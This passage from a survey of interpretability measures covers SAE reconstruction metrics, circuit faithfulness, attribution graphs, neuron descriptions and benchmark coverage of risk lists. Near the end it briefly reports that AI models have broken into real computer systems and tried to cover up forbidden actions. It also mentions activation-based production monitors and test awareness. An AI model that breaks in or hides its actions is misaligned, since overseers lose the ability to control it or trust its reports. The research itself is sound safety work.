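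Zero ablation is still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) both report loss recovered relative to it, and the latter also reports the raw increase in loss. With both numbers, a reader can divide the raw increase by one minus the loss recovered to find how much zero ablation would increase the loss. In the opening example, this is 1 ÷ (1 − 10/11), or 11 nats.

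### Loss as an amount of training compute

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, objected that loss recovered understates the damage. It weights every nat equally, but going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Most of the fall in loss comes from common words and simple grammar, which a model learns early in training, and much less comes from the abilities that separate a strong model from a mediocre one. Bushnaq argued that an SAE could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat.

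The replacement that he and others favored is the *compute-equivalent loss*. It asks how much computation someone would need to train an ordinary model whose loss matches the spliced-in loss, as a share of what the original model took. Loss typically falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, so researchers can read the answer off the curve. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Then

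compute share = (original loss ÷ spliced-in loss)^20

With an original loss of 2 and an ablated loss of 13, this invented curve gives:

| Spliced-in loss | Loss recovered | Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 99.6% | 67% |
| 2.10 | 99.1% | 38% |
| 2.24 | 97.8% | 10% |
| 3.00 | 90.9% | 0.03% |

The best-known real case is similar to the third row. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. Loss recovered was 98.2% relative to zero ablation, yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Gao and colleagues put the 10% in their main text and the 98.2% in a footnote, explaining that even a very poor account of the model can score highly against zero ablation.

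Bushnaq knew of no better result at the time and guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%, or worse. The estimate was rough because few papers gave enough information to convert their scores.

Other researchers broadly accepted the criticism of loss recovered but had reservations about the replacement. Conmy called compute-equivalent loss a useful but compute-intensive alternative, because it requires the losses of smaller models as well as the SAE and the model itself. Leo Gao replied that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large model, and that many model families already include some. Conmy also worried that the measure would not carry over between attention, MLP and residual-stream sites. Gao answered that this affects any measure based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model hold information of different importance. Conmy then withdrew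 that objection, since researchers could rescale the compute figure for each site just as they rescale the loss.

Finding the right curve is harder, and a modest error in fitting it can change the answer severalfold. In the invented example, a loss of 2.24 corresponds to 10% of the compute if the exponent is −0.05, but 32% if it is −0.1.

The 10% figure means that two models have the same average loss, though they may fail on different things. It doesn't mean that the SAE explains a tenth of GPT-4's behavior. Bushnaq's argument also assumes that training compute is a fair measure of how much a model has learned, which is plausible but hard to test. The 10% is best read as evidence that the reconstruction loses a lot, which is easy to miss from the 98.2% figure.

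One participant in the discussion suggested a more direct check: give the damaged model an ordinary exam. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. The last column subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

| Model | Original | With SAE | Share of above-chance score kept |
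|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 97% |

These results look much better than the 10%-of-compute figure, although they come from different models and SAEs. They also cover only the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests. A model could keep nearly all of its score and still lose some rarer ability that matters more for safety.

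### Changes that the loss misses

Suppose the original model gives the true next token a probability of 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%. With the reconstruction in place, it gives the true token 50%, the second 10% and the third 40%. The loss depends only on the true token's probability, so it is 0.69 both times and loss recovered is 100%, even though the model's second choice has changed.

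*KL divergence* compares the full predictions. For each possible token, it multiplies the original probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the original and new probabilities, and then adds up the results:

KL = sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the original probability and *q* is the new one. The example gives 0.5 × ln(1) + 0.4 × ln(4) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), which is 0.42. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two predictions are identical.

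Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide changes in the model's predictions. If the reconstruction halves the probability of the true token in one place and doubles it in another, the two changes in loss cancel out, but both KL divergences are positive, so they add up.

The loss can even improve when the reconstruction is wrong. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Inserting an SAE in some early layers lowered their loss. *C2R* (2026), which tests an SAE training method, counts a loss recovered of 1 or more as full recovery. But a score above 1 means the spliced model predicts differently from the original, even if it predicts better. The paper also reports a score based on KL divergence, which would detect such a change.

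One participant in the forum debate doubted that an explanation needs to preserve every probability, because some differences between unlikely tokens may be noise. If the original model gives the correct token a much higher probability than the spliced model does, the reconstruction has probably lost something interesting. Changes among the wrong tokens are harder to interpret. KL divergence is a reasonable compromise because it weights each token by its original probability, so it mostly ignores tokens to which the original model gave low probability. For alignment, though, the wrong tokens can matter a great deal, because a harmful answer that a model tends to give may never appear as the correct continuation in a sample of web text.

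But KL divergence has the same problem of scale as the loss. Bushnaq argued that a given KL divergence probably reflects more lost structure in GPT-4 than in the much weaker GPT-2, because a small part of GPT-4's machinery may be enough to get the common cases right. Some researchers turn KL divergence into a percentage by comparing it with that of an ablated run, as in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), but the result again depends on the choice of baseline.

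### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

Wes Gurnee used KL divergence to test whether an SAE's errors change the model's predictions more than other errors of the same size. In GPT-2 small, Gurnee replaced activations with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. This suggested that SAEs make systematic errors in directions the model depends on, which a measure of distance alone cannot detect.

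The comparison depends on how the random errors are chosen. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Much of each random error probably fell in directions that hardly affect the model. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore tried more realistic errors. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, and used the direction from one to the other as the error. They also tried the direction between two real activations.

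With either baseline, the SAE's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, they caused about as much KL divergence as the realistic random errors, but the comparison varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues write that the effect disappears in this follow-up work, which is a little stronger than the layer-by-layer results support.

Doing no worse than random is still a low standard for a method meant to find what the model uses. A good reconstruction should make its errors where the model is least sensitive to them. SAEs trained "end to end", to match the model's predictions rather than its activations, come closer to this. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving a short way in the direction of these SAEs' errors changed the model's output little, but beyond a distance of about 50 the output changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are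 about 82 apart on average.

A low spliced-in loss doesn't show that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose dictionary directions had to stay near their random starting points matched, and sometimes beat, ordinary ReLU SAEs on loss and KL divergence. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of a dictionary with an entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, even though its reconstructions would be perfect and splicing them in would not raise the loss.

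Both measures are also averages over tokens. Gurnee found that many reconstructions did about as much damage as random errors, while many others did far more. If an SAE added 10 nats to the loss on one token in 100,000, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001 nats.

### More than one layer at a time

Most of the figures above come from replacing activations at a single layer. Every other layer still runs on the model's own weights, including the layers that computed the original activation. The test therefore shows how much of one intermediate state the SAE preserves, but little about how the model produced that state or what the later layers do with it.

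To trace a computation through the network in terms of SAE features, researchers would ideally insert SAEs at several layers at once. Chen and colleagues did this with published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

| SAEs inserted | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 9.88 |
| 7 | 7.83 |
| 10 | 9.89 |
| 15 | 11.00 |

The increase isn't smooth, perhaps because each test used a different set of layers. But with only five SAEs, the model did worse than one that ignores context and guesses tokens by their overall frequency. With 15, the loss was close to 11.8, which is what guessing uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give. Each SAE adds its own error, and the later ones also receive distorted activations unlike those they trained on. SAEs that each score well alone can therefore fail almost completely when used together. Researchers who trace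 circuits with SAEs often add the missing error back at each layer, which restores the model's performance but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

*Parameter decomposition* splits up the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine its calculations, instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and trained a second network to estimate how important each piece is for each token. On average, about 205 of nearly 10,000 active pieces had any importance at a given position.

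They also reported compute-equivalent loss, using the point in the model's own training at which it first reached the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

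The 82.4% shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The more interesting claim is that a small selection of pieces accounts for each prediction, and the relevant figures for that are the 8.0% and 11.8%, not the 82.4%. The table also shows that the compute scale is steep near the top, where a loss increase of about 0.01 nats lowers the score by almost 18 percentage points.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that their 8–27% compares favorably with the 10% for GPT-4, because they decomposed every layer and Gao and colleagues replaced only one. Covering the whole model is much harder. But their model is tiny, and Bushnaq, who had earlier expressed doubts about SAEs, made an exception for models so small that they have little performance to lose. The two percentages may also use different baselines. A model partway through training usually has a higher loss than one whose training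 was planned to end at that point, so comparing a model with its own training history tends to give a higher percentage.

The researchers also ran a harsher test. If a piece is unimportant for a given token, running it at any strength should make little difference. They searched for the combinations of strengths that did the most damage, changing only the supposedly unimportant part of each piece. KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable. Even so, the result limits what can be concluded from the percentages, because the pieces labeled unimportant are unimportant only under some combinations of strengths.

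*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied parameter decomposition to larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

### Changing the model to fit the explanation

Chen and colleagues reduced the spliced-in loss with less compute by adjusting the model and leaving the SAE unchanged. They used *low-rank adaptation*, a standard technique for retraining a model with little compute, which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. They trained these corrections so that the model with the SAE would make the same predictions as the original model without it.

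With published SAEs for Gemma 2 models, this closed 30–55% of the gap between the spliced-in and original losses. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. In a per-token comparison, however, the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

In the Gemma 2 experiments, the researchers corrected only the layers after the SAE. The SAE therefore received the same activations and produced the same reconstructions as before, with no new features in its dictionary and no change in variance explained. All of the improvement came from later layers adapting to an imperfect input. Correcting just the next layer gave 88% of the benefit, which suggests that a fairly simple adjustment accounts for most of it.

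The better score therefore describes the adapted model with the SAE in place. If a developer deployed that combination, this would be a real gain, because the information passing through that layer would have to go through the SAE's features, though the corrections themselves would still need explaining. If the developer deploys the original model, the score is less informative about it. The adapted model can match the original's predictions while computing them differently. For example, a later layer might learn to guess a missing feature from its context.

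Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some uses, but they give some evidence that the change is mild. Adaptation brought the activations in later layers slightly closer to those of the original model, so the corrections don't seem to change the computation much. The team had not yet tested whether the method helps researchers find more accurate circuits in the original model. Until someone does, the 30–55% is best treated as a measure of how well the model can adapt to the SAE's errors, and the loss before adaptation remains the better guide to how much of the original model the SAE captures.

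## How much of a behavior a circuit or a written explanation accounts for

A *circuit* is a small set of a model's parts that researchers think produces one behavior. It should explain how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, whereas a good reconstruction preserves the information at one point in the computation. To measure how much of the behavior a circuit accounts for, researchers ablate everything outside it and test how well the remaining parts reproduce the behavior.

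The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit the paper found for this task contains 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, the separate units inside its attention blocks. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

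The researchers scored the model by its *logit difference*, which is the logarithm of the odds it gives the right name over the wrong one. The whole model averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The circuit alone fell short by 0.46, which leaves odds of about 22 to 1:

faithfulness = circuit's logit difference ÷ whole model's logit difference = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87%

The circuit has 18% of the heads, but most of them matter at only one position in the sentence, so Wang and colleagues also give its size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Neither figure includes the MLP blocks, which they left running when they tested the circuit. When they switched off every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads and all of the MLP blocks together.

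### Faithful but incomplete

Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit:

- *Faithfulness*: it performs the task as well as the whole model.
- *Completeness*: it contains every part that the model uses for the task.
- *Minimality*: it contains no irrelevant parts.

A faithful circuit can be seriously incomplete. Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and either can produce the answer alone. A circuit containing only A is 100% faithful. If a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model still answers correctly through B. The completeness test makes this comparison for every set of parts in the circuit, and a complete circuit should lose as much performance as the model each time. A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so researchers can only sample them or search for the ones where the circuit and the model differ most.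 The minimality test checks whether each part of the circuit is needed by looking for a set of other parts whose removal makes that part clearly affect performance.

Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name only after someone disables the heads that normally do so. An account of ordinary runs could leave out the backups, but anyone who wanted to remove a dangerous ability by disabling its circuit would need to know about them. The 26-head circuit includes some backups and came closer to completeness than a simpler faithful circuit, but it still failed the hardest tests.

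*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyzes circuit completeness in terms of logic gates. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so damaging only one changes nothing, and a search that relies on such damage misses both. An AND gate needs both inputs, so restoring only one in a damaged model changes nothing. In what the paper calls an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. The proposed method combines damage with restoration to find all three kinds of gate and tell them apart.

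### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices this involves, including the size of the parts, the values that replace them and the token positions affected. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all six choices the same way. When they varied the method on published circuits, the scores changed substantially.

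Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablating either heads or individual connections. If they keep 26 heads and ablate the others, every connection among the 26 still works, including connections that the explanation doesn't mention. Ablating connections is a stricter test because it can remove those too. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of specific connections but tested it by ablating heads.

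The replacement values determine how much of the task the circuit has to perform itself. Wang and colleagues used average activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who but preserves the grammar, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that a name should come next. *Resample ablation*, which uses activations from a single altered sentence, gave lower scores than averages did. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the circuit's task. On that view, the 87% figure is correct but measures something narrower than how much of the behavior we understand.

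Like loss recovered, faithfulness can exceed 100%. GPT-2 small has attention heads that lower the score of the correct name, and a circuit without them may score that name higher than the whole model does.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, deals with this by reporting two numbers. It fixes the models, prompts and ablation method, and measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. One number is the average faithfulness across those sizes, and the other is the average distance from 1. If a method's circuits scored 0.7 at one size and 1.3 at another, the first number would be a perfect 1.0, but the second would be 0.3. MIB also includes a small model with a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right connections. The shared rules make methods comparable, though a different ablation might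 still give different scores.

Measuring at several sizes is useful because a small circuit may not work at all. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of automatically discovered circuits for the indirect-object task, each containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. On a scale where the whole model scores 1, circuits found with one quick method scored between −0.85 and 0.40 on the kind of sentence they came from, and between −0.62 and 0.42 on other variants of the task. A circuit's share of the connections therefore doesn't measure how well it works. These results also can't show whether a good circuit would carry over to new kinds of sentences, because the circuits didn't work on the kind they came from.

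The size of a circuit also depends on how much of the output it has to reproduce. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce a model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. A researcher who scores only those tokens will therefore find a smaller circuit than one who scores every token's probability.

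### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

One attention head can perform many unrelated functions, which limits what a circuit made of heads can explain. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits from learned features instead. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the MLP blocks from that layer onward. In the *replacement model*, the transcoder replaces all the MLP blocks, while the attention blocks stay the same.

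For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy tokens, the researchers kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. The 50% figure also measures agreement only on the top choice and leaves out cases where the original was wrong, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

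To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back and fix the attention patterns at their original values, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. The *attribution graph* for the prompt shows how its tokens and the active features influence each other and the output. Each added error appears as an *error node*, which influences other nodes but has no inputs, so researchers can't trace its causes.

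Two scores measure how much influence comes from error nodes:

- The *completeness score* takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, and averages it with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. (It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness.)
- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that someone can trace all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node.

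Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from errors, and each of those features gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each further step with the same split multiplies the replacement score by another 0.8, so longer explanations get lower replacement scores.

Real graphs show a similar pattern. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the replacement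 scores. The match must be partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt, but the calculation shows why a small difference at each step can become a large one. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports a similar gap for two graphs about capital cities, with averages of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it before reading it. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

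| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the paper are simpler still. They show only the parts that Ameisen and colleagues found noteworthy and leave out dull but necessary steps, so the team chose not to measure how much those parts explain.

Neither score measures whether the graph matches the original model, and the replacement model may reach the same output by a different route. The researchers tested this by disturbing features in the original model and measuring the effects. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the same ordering. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.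 The graphs are therefore fairly good for forming hypotheses about nearby steps, but much less reliable for long chains of steps.

### From one graph to a share of behavior

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Combining this with the other shares gives a rough idea of how quickly coverage shrinks:

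| Share | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with satisfying insight | 25% | 25% |
| Influence traceable to the prompt | 61% | 15% |
| Completeness kept after typical pruning | 80% | 12% |

The 12% is an illustration, not an estimate for any model. The 61% comes from one prompt on the 18-layer model, and the graphs that gave good insight probably had better scores than most, which would make the 12% too low, although other omissions make it too high. "Satisfying insight" is the researchers' own judgment, and the prompts they tried are not a random sample of what users ask. Multiplying by the 50% agreement between the replacement model and the original would count many of the same reconstruction errors twice, since the graph scores already include them.

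None of the scores drops when a graph fails to explain attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step works through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Such a graph can have a high replacement score even though it misses the most interesting part.

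The share can also be lowest on the prompts that matter most to safety researchers. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text, as attacks often are.

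### Written descriptions of neurons and features

The labels on a graph's nodes limit how informative the graph can be. Researchers usually label a feature, or have a language model label it, based on the passages that activate it most strongly. They can then report the share of features or neurons that have a good label.

In 2023, OpenAI made the first large attempt to explain neurons in writing, covering all 307,200 neurons in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, reached 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 still leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites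 this study as one reason researchers turned from neurons to learned features.

Recent results are much better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and write a description of each neuron. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

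That figure combines two things that a reader needs to separate. A description has high *precision* if the neuron fires only when the description applies, and high *recall* if the neuron fires whenever it applies. Suppose that a neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and that the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. By the judge's reading, the description then fits 95 of the passages where the neuron fires and 4,995 where it doesn't:

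- precision = 95 ÷ 100 = 95%
- recall = 95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

The description fits nearly every passage where the neuron fires, but in 98% of the passages that the description fits, the neuron does not fire. A test with equal numbers of firing and random passages would show the 95% but not the 98%. These numbers are invented, and the description would not be the cause of some of the judge's mistakes, but any test on rare features has this problem.

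Researchers who start from a feature's strongest activations will mostly notice poor precision, because they never see the passages where the feature should have fired but didn't. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such gaps by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Many features seemed to mean "say 'during'", but none was active on all twelve prompts. They also describe a known problem in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Someone who labeled that feature "US cities" and used it as a detector would miss those two cities. A detector based on a feature labeled "deception" could similarly miss the cases the researcher was looking for.

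A description of what activates a neuron may also leave out how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description of its activations didn't mention "John". When they looked at outputs instead, they found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

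Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the color of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other, which turned out to concern numerical color codes, had no effect. The researchers then made ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which feature in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature. Adding each feature's output words and the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355. The test was small, but the first score suggests that ordinary descriptions of similar features are almost no help in predicting which one affects the answer.

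Tigges and colleagues tested effects more directly. They switched a neuron off, then fed the model activations that a judge had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered restorable, not of all the damage. The result is stronger than recognizing the right passages, but it applies only to the range where the neuron fires unusually strongly.

### Explanations that guarantee performance

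All of these scores depend on a choice of ablation, test passages or judge. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues avoided that in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by using explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers' task was to pick the largest number from a list.

Running the model on every possible list and counting the right answers proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. But for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, this takes 16,777,216 runs. A researcher who understands the model can write a shorter proof. If the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, the researcher can measure how strongly attention favors larger numbers, bound the effect of anything that might interfere, and so cover many lists at once. An explanation can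 therefore be scored by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. If a model is right 99% of the time and a short proof guarantees 80%, the explanation accounts for at least 80 of those 99 percentage points, without assuming anything about the remaining inputs.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger bounds. The method is therefore a useful check on understanding, because a vague or mistaken explanation can't produce a short proof with a strong bound.

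The main obstacle is noise with no simple structure. Suppose a model has 100 small errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for a total of 1.0. These allowances accumulate through the network, so a guarantee can become worthless even when the explanation is broadly right. A language model has far more sources of such error, and its desired behavior is much harder to define than "pick the largest number".

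### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Some of the researchers who developed these methods have since changed their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, pointed to a case where Anthropic made a model less aware that it was being tested by subtracting one simple direction from its activations. The long effort toward near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this. In Nanda's experience, SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

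In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that a complete account has proved difficult, while partial answers have become urgent. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators need to find out why models have broken into real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, like those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

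For this kind of work, the share of the model explained is often the wrong measure. An investigator who wants to know why a model deleted a file needs one correct explanation, which may involve only a tiny part of the network. But a partial tool that finds some causes of bad behavior can't rule out others, and ruling them out was the original attraction of complete explanation.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, makes the most optimistic case for still studying individual neurons. Cammarata, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 neuron study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because they had studied an old image model with unusual flaws. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none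 to 99–100%. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large language models.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts that the Qwen model had selected for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If a few strong activations account for most of the model's performance, a complete explanation might need far fewer descriptions than the number of neurons suggests.

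inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons, however, grew about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look simpler as a percentage while giving researchers more to explain. AI agents that can run experiments on neurons at scale make that growth less daunting than it would have been in 2023, provided that their descriptions predict what the neurons do as well as when they fire.

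## How much of a threat model the benchmarks test

When researchers test a model from outside, the denominator is no longer something inside the network. It is a threat model, or more often a plain list of risks. To find out how much of the list a set of benchmarks tests, an evaluator can build a *coverage matrix*:

1. Write down the risks, one per row.
2. Write down the benchmarks, one per column.
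3. Decide which risks, if any, each question tests.
4. Enter the number of questions in each cell.
5. Decide how many questions a row needs before it counts as covered.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took their rows from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The Code sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess severe, EU-wide dangers. It names 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and 9 propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false information as fact. The columns are six benchmarks with 194,955 questions between them:

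- MMLU, the general-knowledge test, which spans 57 subjects
- BBQ, which tests for social bias
- CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks
- TruthfulQA, which tries to elicit common misconceptions
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions by experts

Experts labeled 597 of the questions by hand. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts, chose the one that agreed with them best (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and had it label the whole collection. A question can have several labels. Five of the 22 rows show how uneven the result is:

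| Risk | BBH | BBQ | Common-senseQA | HLE | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2,330 | 4,018 | 9,094 | 1,852 | 88,648 | 738 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

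The share of rows that these benchmarks cover depends on the rule in step 5:

| What a row needs | Rows covered | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 question | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Questions from at least 2 benchmarks | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| At least 100 questions | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| At least 1,000 questions | 6 of 22 | 27% |

Coverage also depends on how finely the list is divided. The Code groups its concerns under four broad dangers: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control. Prandi and colleagues assigned capabilities and propensities to each of the four, and every danger has at least some questions. Counted by these four categories instead of 22, the same questions give 100% coverage. No list gives a definitive figure, since the Code's own list of capabilities and propensities is explicitly incomplete.

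### What a filled cell can rest on

The study's headline figures, 61.6% of questions for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance, are unweighted averages over the six benchmarks. Hallucination accounts for 7% of the questions in BBQ, 36% in BBH, 74% in HLE, 77% in MMLU, 83% in CommonsenseQA and 93% in TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, counts as much as MMLU, with 115,700. If every question counted equally, the figures would be about 54% for hallucination and 19% for unreliable performance. The two shares overlap because one question can count toward both.

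Most of the hallucination questions are a weak test of hallucination. The majority come from MMLU because the labeling counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, even though the model may not know the answer. Prandi and colleagues consider TruthfulQA's 738 questions, which were written to draw out false statements, much better evidence.

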